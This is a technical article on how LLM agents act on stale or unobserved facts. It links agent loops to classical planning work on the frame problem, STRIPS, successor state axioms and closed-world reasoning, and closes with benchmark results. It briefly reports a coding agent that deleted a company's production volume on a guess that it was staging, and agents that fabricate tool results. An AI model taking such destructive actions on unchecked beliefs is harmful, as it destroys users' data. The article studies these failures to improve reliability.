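# Stale beliefs and unobserved state in LLM agent planning

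## How an agent's picture of the world comes to be wrong

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) carries out a task by using tools to read files, query databases, open web pages and run commands. The model plans from the text it has read so far. That text leaves out much about the files and machines involved, and other people and programs keep using them while the agent works. An agent can therefore reason correctly and still do damage, because a fact it relied on changed after it checked, or because it never checked. A stale belief is one that was true when the agent formed it but has since become false. Unobserved state is any fact that bears on the action and that the agent has never seen. Planning theorists and database engineers worked on versions of both problems for decades before language models existed.

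### The loop

Most of these agents run the same loop. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) traces it to ReAct, a 2022 method that alternates written reasoning with tool calls, and says that agents since then have followed the template of running a model repeatedly on a growing text log. Bolin (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program first builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. If it requests a call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final message, and a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

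After a tool call in Codex, the new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the servers can reuse earlier computation and long runs need much less of it. An observation from the first minute therefore stays in the text word for word, even after the thing it describes has changed, until the conversation grows past a set length and Codex replaces it with a shorter version. If the working directory changes halfway through, Codex adds a message about the new directory but leaves the earlier message in place, and the model has to work out which one is current.

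Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for the loop behind Claude Code, describes the same accumulation. When a user resumes a session, the program restores the full context, including the files the agent read and its analysis, so yesterday's readings come back as text. When the context nears its size limit, the program, like Codex, shortens the conversation, in this case by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost. A summary could also keep the conclusion that a disk is unused but omit when the agent checked.

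### State, observation and belief

The state is everything that is true of the environment at a given moment, whether or not the agent has seen it. An observation is what a tool call, message or screenshot shows the agent about the state at one moment. A belief is what the agent treats as true in its plan. *EvoBelief* (2026) defines it almost identically, as what the agent "currently takes to be true about this situation". Using the word this way doesn't require knowing what goes on inside the model. An agent that deletes a disk has acted on the belief that the disk is expendable, even if it never wrote that down.

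Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, put the loop into equations, and these make it easy to see where the trouble gets in. At step $t$ the agent has a belief $b_t$ and a goal $g$. It forms a plan from those two,

$$p_t = \Phi(b_t, g),$$

and turns the plan into an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the true state $s_t$:

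$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = T(s_t, a_t).$$

The agent plans from its belief $b_t$, but the outcome of its action depends on the actual state $s_t$. It then observes part of the new state and updates its belief. (Lin and colleagues call $b_t$ a belief state, a term planning theory uses more strictly to mean the set of states the agent considers possible, or a probability for each.) Differences between $b_t$ and $s_t$ are often harmless, because most of an agent's mistaken beliefs about a computer don't affect what it is doing. They matter when they involve a precondition, which is a fact that must hold for an action to work and be safe.

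### A volume to delete

Suppose an agent is clearing out unused storage to cut a company's cloud bill. Yesterday afternoon it found a storage volume, a virtual disk that machines in a data centre can attach and use. The volume wasn't attached to any machine, it had a backup, and it was in the test environment, where engineers try things out away from real customers. The agent plans to delete the volume today, which requires all three conditions to still hold.

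| Precondition | What the agent saw | When |
|---|---|---|
| No machine has the volume attached | Status "available" in a listing | Yesterday, 15:00 |
| The volume belongs to the test environment | A label reading "test" | Yesterday, 15:00 |
| A backup holds everything now on the volume | A snapshot made at 02:00 yesterday | That it exists: yesterday, 15:05. That it holds everything: never |

The agent's belief that the volume has a backup is the weakest of the three. Amazon describes a snapshot on AWS, its cloud, as a copy of the data at one point in time, so the snapshot's existence is no evidence about anything written later. The belief also depends on the agent's belief about attachment, because if nobody has attached the volume since 02:00 yesterday, nobody has written to it. A status of "available" doesn't show whether anyone has attached it since then, because it describes only the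 volume's state at the time of the reading.

The effect of an action is the change it makes to the state, and the commit is the moment the system applies that change. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026) states that a deleted volume's data is gone unless the owner has set a retention rule that keeps deleted volumes for a while. The instructions recommend checking the volume's status and suggest taking a snapshot first, but the only obstacle they name is that AWS refuses to delete a volume that a machine is using. AWS's technical reference, *DeleteVolume*, also requires the status "available" and adds that a volume can remain in a "deleting" state for several minutes after the call. AWS therefore enforces only one of the agent's three preconditions. If the agent is wrong about the environment or the backup, these instructions describe no check that would stop the deletion.

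### Four routes to a wrong belief

Something other than the agent may have changed the state. For example, a colleague might have attached the volume overnight, written a week's results to it and detached it again. The status is still "available", as it was yesterday, but the snapshot lacks the new data. AWS's *Amazon EBS volume lifecycle* describes detaching a volume from one machine and attaching it to another as part of normal use. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how agents can maintain handed-over knowledge, breaks such knowledge into small checkable facts (a path exists, a command accepts a certain option) and lets each one switch between true and false regardless of what the agent does. Even without an adversary, a fact that the agent's current work doesn't involve goes unchecked, and the next task that depends on it uses the old value. Automated processes can change the state too. AWS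 lets customers schedule snapshots and set rules for how long to keep them, and such a rule can remove the backup overnight. Permissions can also lapse, since the manager who agreed to the deletion yesterday may have changed their mind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-lived memory, describes old approvals and commitments that remain binding in the agent's records after they cease to be valid.

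The agent's own action may not have done what the agent expected. *Yesterday the agent ordered the snapshot itself, the tool returned "success", and no snapshot exists.* *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists this as a "silent no-op", in which the tool returns success but changes nothing, among failures gathered from public issue reports about agent software. Lin and colleagues describe a "turn off lights" command that works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the lights on because of a network delay or a system error. An agent that assumes the lights are off because it sent the command will be wrong one time in ten. Strictly speaking, such a belief is not stale, since it was never true.

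A third possibility is that the agent never observed the fact and guessed it. Once the guess is in the plan, it looks the same as a fact the agent has read. *The agent never read the label, and assumed the volume was a test volume because its name begins with "test".* Something similar happened when a coding agent deleted a production volume belonging to PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software. According to heise's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent later wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would stay within the staging environment.

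An agent can also receive the evidence and fail to use it. For example, this morning's listing shows that someone relabelled the volume "production", but the plan still treats it as a test volume. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes one form of this, belief inertia, in which the agent acts, decides what the result must be before seeing it, and keeps that belief when the observation contradicts it. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, use a broader term, state drift, for cases where the relevant fact is in the context but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. They distinguish failing to maintain the state from failing to acquire it. Fetching more documents does not fix a failure to maintain the state, because the agent already has the relevant fact.

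The agent's log is usually enough for a fair guess about which of these happened. If the log holds no observation of the fact, the agent filled it in or inferred it from a command it had sent. If the latest observation contradicts the belief, the agent didn't use that observation. If the latest observation supports the belief but the environment is different, either the environment changed afterward or the observation was already out of date when the agent received it. *AgentRobustBench* also lists tools that succeed but return a cached copy of the underlying state, so an agent that lists the volumes again this morning may get yesterday's listing. More than one of these can happen together. For example, the snapshot may have failed silently yesterday, and the agent may have skipped over this morning's notice that it failed.

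### Failures of other kinds

Many bad deletions have nothing to do with wrong beliefs. A useful test is whether the same action would have been right if the belief had been true. In all four variants above it would have been, since the agent's job was to delete a volume that was unattached, in the test environment and fully backed up.

If a user asks only for a list of unused volumes and the agent deletes one, the agent is wrong even if its beliefs about the volume are accurate, because it has lost sight of the goal. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) treats this kind of drift as one way that recovery from a failed tool call goes wrong, alongside endless retries and made-up answers.

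An agent that lacks skill fails the test too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of work on agent failures, lists typical errors: wrong argument values, names of functions that do not exist, badly formatted output, and redundant calls. An agent that picks the right volume but then passes the identifier of a different one would have failed even with a fresher reading. Poor reasoning can be hard to tell from unused evidence, since in both cases the agent has the right information and reaches the wrong answer. Fan and colleagues count a failure as a reasoning failure only if the agent uses the current value in its trace and then goes wrong.

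Invention is a more awkward case because it passes the test. If an agent justifies a deletion by citing a snapshot whose identifier appears in no tool output, the deletion would have been fine had the snapshot existed, but the agent had no basis for believing it did. In the clearest form, which *AgentAbstain* (2026) lists in its table of failure patterns, the agent makes no tool calls and fabricates its entire response. An agent that fills in a missing fact has at least some evidence, such as a name, a convention or the last ten volumes it looked at. This is a difference of degree, and not everyone draws a line there. Lin and colleagues define agent hallucinations as fictitious or erroneous operations driven by overconfidence, which also covers many filled gaps. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a guess from a name is often correct and a user may want the agent to keep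 making such guesses when little depends on them, whereas it is hard to think of a setting where a user would want invented facts.

### Longer runs and write access

A longer run leaves more time between reading a fact and relying on it, and the agent relies on more facts. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, each user prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Suppose, for illustration, that every action relies on one belief with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. A chain of 10 actions then contains at least one wrong belief about 10 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.99^{10}$), and a chain of 100 about 63 per cent. Real beliefs are not independent, so fewer runs may go wrong, but an agent that has mistaken the production environment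 for the test environment can get dozens of actions wrong as a result. In February, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code was working on its own for longer.

Tests of long tasks may understate how hard it is to keep an agent's picture of the world accurate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by the time a skilled person would need and designs them to be self-contained. METR notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with an existing code base. An agent's oldest beliefs are likely to be part of this prior knowledge, which self-contained tasks do not require.

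An agent with write access can act on a wrong belief, whereas an agent that can only read will put its mistake about the volume in a report, where someone may catch it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside systems, and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use, as estimated from downloads, which do not measure how often agents call a tool. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though some move money. In the Claude Code sessions, the share spent on operating software (deploying, configuring and monitoring it) also grew, from 14 to 21 per cent over the seven months.

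Claude Code's loop can run read-only tools in parallel, but it runs tools that change state one at a time so that the agent's own calls don't conflict. This doesn't protect against changes made by others, such as the colleague who attaches the volume overnight. Deleting the volume also removes what the agent would need to inspect to correct its belief, which most edits don't do.

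## The assumption that nothing changes unless an action changes it

When the agent returns to the storage volume today, it has only yesterday's readings. To delete the volume, it must assume those readings are still true. This usually works because most facts about a disk don't change overnight, and an agent that re-read everything before every step would get very little done. The assumption that a fact stays the same unless a known action changes it is the persistence default. People rely on it without noticing, but researchers who wanted programs to plan in formal logic had to write it down. We can use their versions to work out exactly how a belief based on the default can become wrong.

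### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove, in formal logic, that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. The proof failed because their premises did not guarantee that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person would still be at home. They had to add a premise that looking up a number changes neither fact.

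A frame axiom states that a given action leaves a given fact unchanged. The frame problem is how to reach such conclusions without writing out every axiom. For M actions and N facts, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* puts the number of axioms at almost MN, because most actions don't change most facts. With 10 actions and 100 facts, that is up to 1,000 axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in lecture slides on knowledge representation, put the number at about twice MN, because facts that stay true and facts that stay false need separate axioms. An engineer describing a cloud account this way would have to write, for example, that relabelling a volume doesn't detach it, that detaching it doesn't relabel it, and that deleting one volume leaves every other volume's snapshots in place.

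The premise that the other person is at home can fail. Looking up their number doesn't make them leave, but they may go out for a walk while the caller is looking it up. A frame axiom covers only what the action does, so it doesn't rule out changes that other people make in the meantime.

### The STRIPS rule

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, proposed a shortcut for a robot that had to find its way around and push boxes. Each action gets a description with three parts: a precondition, a delete list of facts that may no longer hold afterwards, and an add list of facts that will. For everything else, the planner assumes that "the unnamed relations remain valid". If $B_{t-1}$ is the planner's list of facts before action $a_t$, the list afterwards is

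$$B_t = (B_{t-1} \setminus D(a_t)) \cup A(a_t),$$

the old list minus the deleted facts $D$, plus the added facts $A$. In an earlier system, built by Green, the program might have to prove after every robot move that a box was still where it had been. In STRIPS the box's position simply stays on the list.

This example applies the rule to the volume labelled v in the table. The agent handles two other volumes, u and w, first.

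| Event | Deleted from the list | Added to the list | What the list then holds about v |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads v yesterday | – | – | Exists, unattached, test, has a snapshot |
| The agent deletes w | w exists, w is unattached | – | The same |
| The agent takes a snapshot of u | – | u has a snapshot | The same |
| A colleague attaches v overnight, writes to it and detaches it | Nothing, as the agent doesn't know of it | Nothing | The same |
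| The agent deletes v | v exists, v is unattached, v is a test volume | – | Has a snapshot |

The planner allows an action when it can prove the precondition from its own list, without checking the cloud account, so the deletion goes ahead. The rule also doesn't account for elapsed time, so the list is the same after an idle night as after a one-second pause. Estimating how likely a fact is to still be true the next morning requires probabilities, which the rule doesn't have.

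Nilsson and Fikes put a fact on the delete list of a robot's action if it might no longer be true after the action, and they accepted that this would sometimes delete facts that were still true. An engineer could be equally cautious here and have every "attach" delete the belief that the backup is complete, even though the machine may write nothing. But the deletion happens only if the planner has a record of the attachment.

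### Successor state axioms

Raymond Reiter's version, from 1991, goes through the facts instead of the actions. For each fact $F$, the designer collects every condition under which an action makes it true, $\gamma_F^+$, and every condition under which an action makes it false, $\gamma_F^-$. A single axiom then fixes the value of $F$ after any action:

$$F(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^+(a,s) \lor \big(F(s) \land \neg\gamma_F^-(a,s)\big).$$

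Here $s$ is a situation, which for Reiter means the sequence of actions so far, and $do(a,s)$ is that sequence with $a$ added to the end. The fact holds afterwards if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action didn't make it false. For 100 facts, this takes 100 axioms, compared with 1,000 frame axioms. This reduction depends on having a complete list of effects, and Brachman and Levesque assume that the person building the knowledge base has written them all down.

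Let $Covered(v)$ mean that a snapshot holds everything now on the volume. Leaving out rarer causes, its axiom is

$$Covered(v, do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow a = snapshot(v) \lor \big(Covered(v,s) \land a \neq write(v) \land a \neq drop(v)\big),$$

where $drop(v)$ removes the snapshot. The snapshot at 02:00 yesterday made $Covered(v)$ true. If the agent works forward through its own actions since then, it finds no write to v and no removal of the snapshot, so the fact is still true. Working through everything that happened, including the colleague's write, gives false. The axiom is correct in both calculations. The trouble is that the agent's history contains only the agent's actions.

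Unlike the STRIPS list, Reiter's form implies that if $Covered(v)$ has become false, somebody wrote to the volume or removed the snapshot. An agent with access to a full record of those two operations could therefore check it to determine whether $Covered(v)$ still holds.

### Four ways to be wrong

Take an agent that starts with some belief about a fact $f$ and updates it only by the STRIPS rule. If the belief is wrong after $n$ steps, at least one of these things must have happened:

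- The starting belief about $f$ was wrong.
- Something other than the agent changed $f$.
- One of the agent's actions changed $f$, and the action's description left that effect out.
- An action's description listed a change to $f$, and the change didn't happen.

The proof is by induction over the steps. Suppose that none of the four happened. Then the belief is right at the start. Now suppose it is right after step $t-1$, and look at the action at step $t$. If the action's description lists a change to $f$, that change took place and nothing else interfered, so $f$ has the value in the description, and the rule gives the belief the same value. If the description doesn't mention $f$, then neither the action nor anything else changed $f$, and the rule leaves the belief alone. In both cases the belief is right after step $t$, and so it is right after every step. A wrong belief therefore requires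 at least one of the four. (The argument treats a fact that is missing from the list as false, which is the closed-world assumption, a separate and bolder one.)

An outside change doesn't always leave a belief false. The colleague attached the volume and later detached it, so the belief "unattached" was false for part of the night but is true this morning.

*Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* contains a version of this argument that the proof assistant Isabelle has checked line by line. It formalises a theorem that Lifschitz published in 1987. The theorem has two main hypotheses: every fact in the starting list is true, and every action does what its description lists and nothing more. If both hold, every fact in the final list is true as well. Negating the hypotheses gives three of the four failures. The fourth, outside change, has no hypothesis of its own because only the plan's actions can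 alter the state in the formal model. Anyone who applies the theorem to a shared cloud account is therefore assuming that nothing else changes the account.

Some of the routes to a wrong belief in the previous section are examples of these four failures. A guess from the volume's name is a starting belief with poor support. A snapshot command that returns "success" and creates nothing is a listed effect that didn't happen, and the rule can't detect this failure because it assumes that actions succeed. Failing to use evidence instead preserves an error that one of the four had already produced. When an agent reads a fact again and accepts the reading, the induction for that fact starts again from the new reading, but an agent that ignores the reading continues from the old start.

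### Where the errors should be

A longer plan gives the four failures more opportunities to occur, but length alone doesn't make an agent's beliefs wrong. If the agent is the only one acting, starts from correct facts, and has complete descriptions of actions that always work, its beliefs will still be correct after a million steps. Many textbook planning problems are set in worlds like that.

An experimenter could test this by running the same cleanup job in a private copy of the account and in the account the whole company uses. If the tools and descriptions are the same, any extra errors in the shared account should involve facts that other people and programs can change, such as what the volume contains or whether a manager still approves of the deletion, and not the volume's creation date, which nobody can change. Within the private copy, errors should follow actions with undocumented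 side effects and tools that report success too readily. Rereading a fact just before using it should remove the errors that had built up in that fact but do little for errors in other facts.

If errors also turned up in a private copy where the starting facts are right, the descriptions are complete and every tool works, the agent would not be applying the rule correctly. The proof rules out such errors for an agent that applies it correctly.

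### The Yale shooting problem

STRIPS handles persistence with bookkeeping outside the logic. Many researchers wanted to state the persistence default inside the logic, once, for all actions and facts. This is hard in classical logic because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, whereas a conclusion drawn from the default has to be withdrawn when someone learns of an exception. So they developed nonmonotonic logics, which allow earlier conclusions to be withdrawn in light of new information. One natural way to use them was to accept the histories that fit the known facts with as little change as possible.

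Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this doesn't give the intended answers. Their scenario became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university. Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred. Loading makes the gun loaded, and firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. Waiting has no listed effect. Two histories fit these premises:

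| | Start | After loading | After waiting | After shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected history | Alive, unloaded | Alive, loaded | Alive, loaded | Dead, loaded |
| Odd history | Alive, unloaded | Alive, loaded | Alive, unloaded | Alive, unloaded |

In the expected history, two things change: the gun becomes loaded and Fred dies. The odd history also has two changes, because the gun becomes loaded and then, for no reason, becomes unloaded during the wait, so Fred survives. Neither history can lose a change and still fit the premises, so the logic gives no basis for preferring one. It implies only that either Fred is dead or the gun became unloaded. Hanks and McDermott described the resulting inferences as much weaker than the intended ones, and found the same problem with each of the logics they used.

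The STRIPS rule and Reiter's axioms give the correct result, that Fred dies, because they tie every change to an action that causes it. Waiting has an empty delete list, so the gun stays loaded. Researchers also found other solutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical frame problem is now more or less solved.

That solution works for reasoning forward from known actions. An agent in a shared system often has to reason backward from what it finds to what must have happened, and then the two ideas can disagree. Suppose the agent ordered a snapshot yesterday and this morning there isn't one. The command may have silently done nothing, or it may have worked and a retention rule deleted the snapshot overnight. Preferring the fewest changes favours the first explanation, which involves none. Trusting the action's description favours the second, because the description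 lists a new snapshot as the effect. Neither principle is evidence of which explanation is right, and the agent needs to know because the same retention rule might delete a second snapshot too.

Even when counting changes gives a single answer, that answer can be wrong. In the volume example, the fewest changes occur if nothing happens overnight, but the colleague did use the volume.

### Indirect effects

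An action can also change facts that nobody would think to include in its description, which is known as the ramification problem. Suppose an agent believes that the March figures are at "reports/march.csv", then renames the directory from "reports" to "reports-2025". The rename succeeds, and the action's description deletes the old name and adds the new one. The description doesn't mention the March file, so the agent keeps its old belief about the path, which is now false. A nightly job that opens the file by its old path will fail, and so will a shortcut to that path.

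In terms of the proof, the action's description left out an effect. The obvious remedy is a longer description, but it is hard to make one complete because an action's indirect effects depend on what else is in the environment. Renaming an empty directory has almost no indirect effects, while renaming one that forty scripts refer to has at least forty.

Nilsson and Fikes gave a partial answer in 1970. They separated primitive facts, which actions change directly, from derived facts, and stored each derived fact with the primitive facts it depends on. In their example, the belief that two boxes are next to each other depends on the position of each box. Before using a derived fact, the planner checks that all the primitive facts it depends on are still on the list. In the directory example, "the March figures are at reports/march.csv" would depend on "the file is in this directory" and "this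 directory's name is reports". The rename deletes the second fact, so the agent can no longer use the old path.

Later action languages, formal notations for describing actions and their effects, allow a general rule instead. *LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a monkey holding a banana. One rule puts the banana wherever the monkey is, so any action that moves the monkey also moves the banana, without a separate entry for each action. A file system would need the rule that a file's path consists of its directory's path and its own name.

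Both methods depend on somebody choosing the right supports. If the agent stores "the volume is unattached" as the support for its belief that the backup is complete, the check passes again as soon as the colleague detaches the volume. The support has to be "nobody has attached the volume since 02:00".

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a more general doubt about the default, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge off then changes a fact about every particle in the universe, so the claim that most actions leave most facts unchanged is true only for a sensible choice of facts. The belief "the snapshot holds everything now on the volume" is somewhat similar, because a write that alters any data on the volume makes it false, even if almost every block stays unchanged. The default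 is much safer for the belief "the snapshot exists".

### How language models do on these problems

A language model agent doesn't normally have a delete list, so the model has to work out from its log which facts still hold. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded, on three collections of puzzles about stacked blocks, crates, trucks and similar things. Each puzzle gives a starting state, a sequence of up to 19 actions and a question, such as whether certain facts hold at the end.

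They compared ordinary prompting with a method that takes the model through the sequence one action at a time, much as STRIPS would. The model first extracts the starting state and the actions. Then, in a separate call for each action, it receives the current state, the action and a plain-English description of what each action requires and does, and writes out the new state of every object. The method also checks that the action is possible. A last call answers the question from the final state.

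The method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on state-tracking questions from 74 to 95 per cent in a set about crates, trucks and hoists, but lowered it from 80 to 53 per cent in a set about moving between connected locations. Wu and Liu suspect that the long list of connections in the second set's starting states caused the drop. The method also sometimes lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. One of the collections had wrong answers in its key. Wu and Liu corrected the ones they found but couldn't check every item, so small differences in these scores mean little.

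Under both methods, Wu and Liu found that models sometimes updated objects that an action didn't affect and sometimes failed to update objects that it did. Models also missed indirect effects. If someone moves the top block of a stack to the table, the block beneath it becomes clear, but a model might update only the block that moved. Models, especially GPT-4o-mini, also invented requirements and declared possible actions impossible. Wu and Liu connect this last error with the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing everything an action requires.

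In these puzzles nobody else acts, every legal action works and the rules are complete. If the starting facts are right, the persistence default can't fail, so the errors must come from how the models read the puzzle and track its state. The puzzles also can't measure how often an agent acts on a stale belief, because nothing in them changes without the agent's action. Wu and Liu call the domains "toy" and note that no comprehensive, realistic benchmark of this kind exists.

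Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested models on the frame problem in the wider philosophical sense of how to tell what is relevant. The model plays a city guide and reads ten facts, among them a broken-down car, a building close to collapse, an ice-cream giveaway and mimosa in bloom. It must decide which facts matter for a route to the library, then revise the route when told that a path is closed and asked to go on to a museum. Oka ran the prompt five times on each of 13 models and scored the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models ranged from 0 to 28.

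These numbers are weak evidence about persistence, because the test has a single scenario and doesn't cover what an action leaves unchanged. The prompt includes no map, so there is no correct route to compare an answer with. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, and no human graded a sample for comparison, which Oka acknowledges as a limitation. One result suggests that the grading was inconsistent. GPT-4o gave the small model Phi-3 a score of 28 and a compressed version of it 19, although Oka says the content of their answers was the same on the surface. At most, the test is evidence that the larger models of early 2025 could separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones in a short list, which is easier than an agent's task of noticing that an unlisted fact matters.

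### A rule or a resemblance

Language models' answers usually agree with the persistence default, but that doesn't show the models are following it. A program running the STRIPS rule cannot alter an object that the action's description doesn't mention. The models in Wu and Liu's study sometimes did, so in those cases they weren't following the rule. Their usual agreement with it could come from copying the previous description, or from training on text in which things mostly stay put. Ishay and Lee provide older evidence for this view. They gave models from 2024 altered versions of a famous river-crossing puzzle. GPT-4 solved three of them, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved none, which suggests the models relied more on familiarity with the original puzzle than on its rules. But those puzzles also require searching for a plan, so the failures may not have been about persistence.

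Slips alone don't settle whether a model has the rule, though, since a person who does long division by the rule also drops a digit now and then. When it took one action at a time, DeepSeek-V3 answered every question correctly on three of the four question types in two of Wu and Liu's puzzle sets, which is hard to explain if it had nothing like the rule. Newer models may make fewer slips, but even a perfect score on such puzzles would fit either explanation.

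A better test would vary things that the rule ignores. An experimenter could add irrelevant objects to the description, change the time since the last reading from a minute to a month, or mention that forty engineers use the same account. An agent that strictly follows the rule would behave the same way in every case. A model that has learned how things usually go should be less sure that the volume is still unattached after a month in a busy account, which would be better behaviour for an agent that deletes disks.

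The answer also affects how to build the agent. If models mostly make bookkeeping errors, a developer can have the model name only the facts that an action changes and let ordinary code carry the rest forward, as STRIPS does. The code wouldn't accidentally change the record of an unrelated object, but it would keep yesterday's reading of the volume for as long as the agent runs, even if the volume has changed since.

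## What agents assume about facts they have not observed

The persistence default carries an old reading forward, so it doesn't apply to facts the agent has never read. The agent that plans to delete the volume has seen a status, a label and a snapshot. It hasn't seen whether a billing job attaches the volume on the first of each month, or whether the company's lawyers have told staff to keep the data. It has to treat each of these facts as true, false or unknown, usually without writing anything down.

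### Three rules for a missing fact

Under the closed-world assumption, anything not recorded as true is false. People read a railway timetable this way when they conclude that there is no 14:10 train because none is listed. Raymond Reiter analysed this assumption for databases in 1978. The open-world assumption treats anything unrecorded as unknown. The local closed-world assumption treats an unrecorded fact as false if the relevant part of the record is complete, and as unknown otherwise.

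Suppose an agent may delete a directory only if it doesn't contain a file called "keep.txt", which colleagues use to mark data they still need. The agent lists the directory with a tool that returns at most 50 files at a time. The tool returns 50 files, none of them "keep.txt", so the directory could still contain that file.

| Rule | Conclusion about "keep.txt" |
|---|---|
| Closed world | It isn't in the directory |
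| Open world | Unknown |
| Local closed world | Not in the directory if the listing is complete; unknown here, because nothing shows that it is |

"Unknown" is the justified conclusion because a directory with exactly 50 files and one with 5,000 could produce the same first page. Requesting the second page may resolve the uncertainty. If that page is empty, the listing was complete, and the local rule lets the agent conclude that "keep.txt" isn't there. A strict open-world agent still couldn't conclude this, however many pages it read, because no tool output includes an explicit statement that the file is absent.

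A full page of results can also be a complete list for part of the directory. If the tool sorts files by name and the fiftieth and last file on the first page is "march.csv", the agent can rule out "keep.txt" if it isn't listed, because it would have come earlier. The agent would need to request the next page to check for "production.csv".

The closed-world rule is riskier when an action requires something to be absent, as most deletions do, than when it requires something to be present. If an action requires a backup or a manager's approval, an agent that wrongly treats a missing record as "false" will refuse to act. But if deleting a storage volume requires that no machine is using it, the same mistake can lead the agent to delete a volume that is in use.

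### Softbots

In the early 1990s, a group at the University of Washington built "softbots", programs that pursued a user's goals by issuing UNIX commands and, later, using internet services. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner for one softbot that applies the local rule using two stores.

The first store holds individual facts, each marked true or false. The second holds statements about where the first is complete. When the softbot runs "ls -a" in the directory /tex, it records the two files it finds, paper.tex and proofs.tex, in the first store. In the second it records

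$$LCW(parent.dir(f, \text{/tex})),$$

which means that for every file $f$, if $f$ is in /tex, the first store contains that fact. This one line replaces an infinite number of negative facts, such as that "foo" isn't in /tex. To answer a question, the softbot looks in the first store. If the fact is missing, it looks in the second, and answers "false" if a completeness statement covers the fact and "unknown" if none does.

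Golden and colleagues describe two ways an action can invalidate a completeness statement. The first is information loss, as when the softbot knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one of them. It no longer knows that file's length, so it withdraws the claim to know them all. The second is domain growth, as when a file of unknown length is added to the directory. The softbot can restore the claim by measuring the new file. If a file is moved out, the claim remains true because the softbot still knows the lengths of the remaining files.

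This bookkeeping covers the softbot's own actions and any other changes it learns about. Golden and colleagues assumed that there were no hidden outside changes, meaning that the world changes more slowly than the softbot plans and acts. If someone else saves a new file in /tex after the listing, the softbot will keep concluding that the file isn't there. Completeness is also more fragile than a single fact, because any new file makes "these are all the files" false but leaves "paper.tex is in /tex" true. According to a footnote, the working softbot gave entries in both stores an expiry time, but the paper doesn't explain how those times were chosen.

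The group wanted completeness statements mainly to save work. On 22 file-handling problems, 13 of which had a solution, the softbot executed 55 steps with them and 724 without. In a typical file search without them, it ran "ls" 16 times more than it needed to. Likewise, if a softbot looking online for an Alaska Airlines flight under $80 knows that the airline's answer covers all its flights, it can stop after asking the airline. Otherwise it has to try every travel agent in the telephone directory. In *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas later gave a more general method that includes the softbots' as a special case.

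### How well language models follow a stated rule

A softbot's code applied the local rule every time, but a language model has to apply it from instructions. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether models do. In one scenario, a service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. Service F has passed its tests, but the prompt contains nothing about its approval. The model must judge whether the statement "Service F may go into production" is true, false or unknown.

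Each of the 320 scenarios comes in three versions, one per rule, which makes 960 questions. The facts are the same in all three. For the local version, the prompt lists the kinds of fact that are complete. If $C$ is that list, and the question is whether $P$ holds for some item when nothing states, denies or implies it, the correct answer is

$$\text{false if } P \in C, \qquad \text{unknown if } P \notin C.$$

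In the closed-world version, $C$ contains every kind of fact, and in the open-world version it is empty. In the Service F example, the local version lists both approval and permission to deploy as complete, so the answer is "false".

In 192 of the scenarios, the answer depends on the rule. The other 128 are controls, where the facts determine the answer under any rule. A program that ignored the rule and always treated missing facts the same way would still answer 70 per cent of the 960 questions correctly. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also count how many of the 192 scenarios a model gets right in all three versions. Such a program would score zero on that measure. The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs.

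| Model | All questions | All three versions right | Local rule, fact type complete: answers "false" | Local rule, fact type not complete: answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
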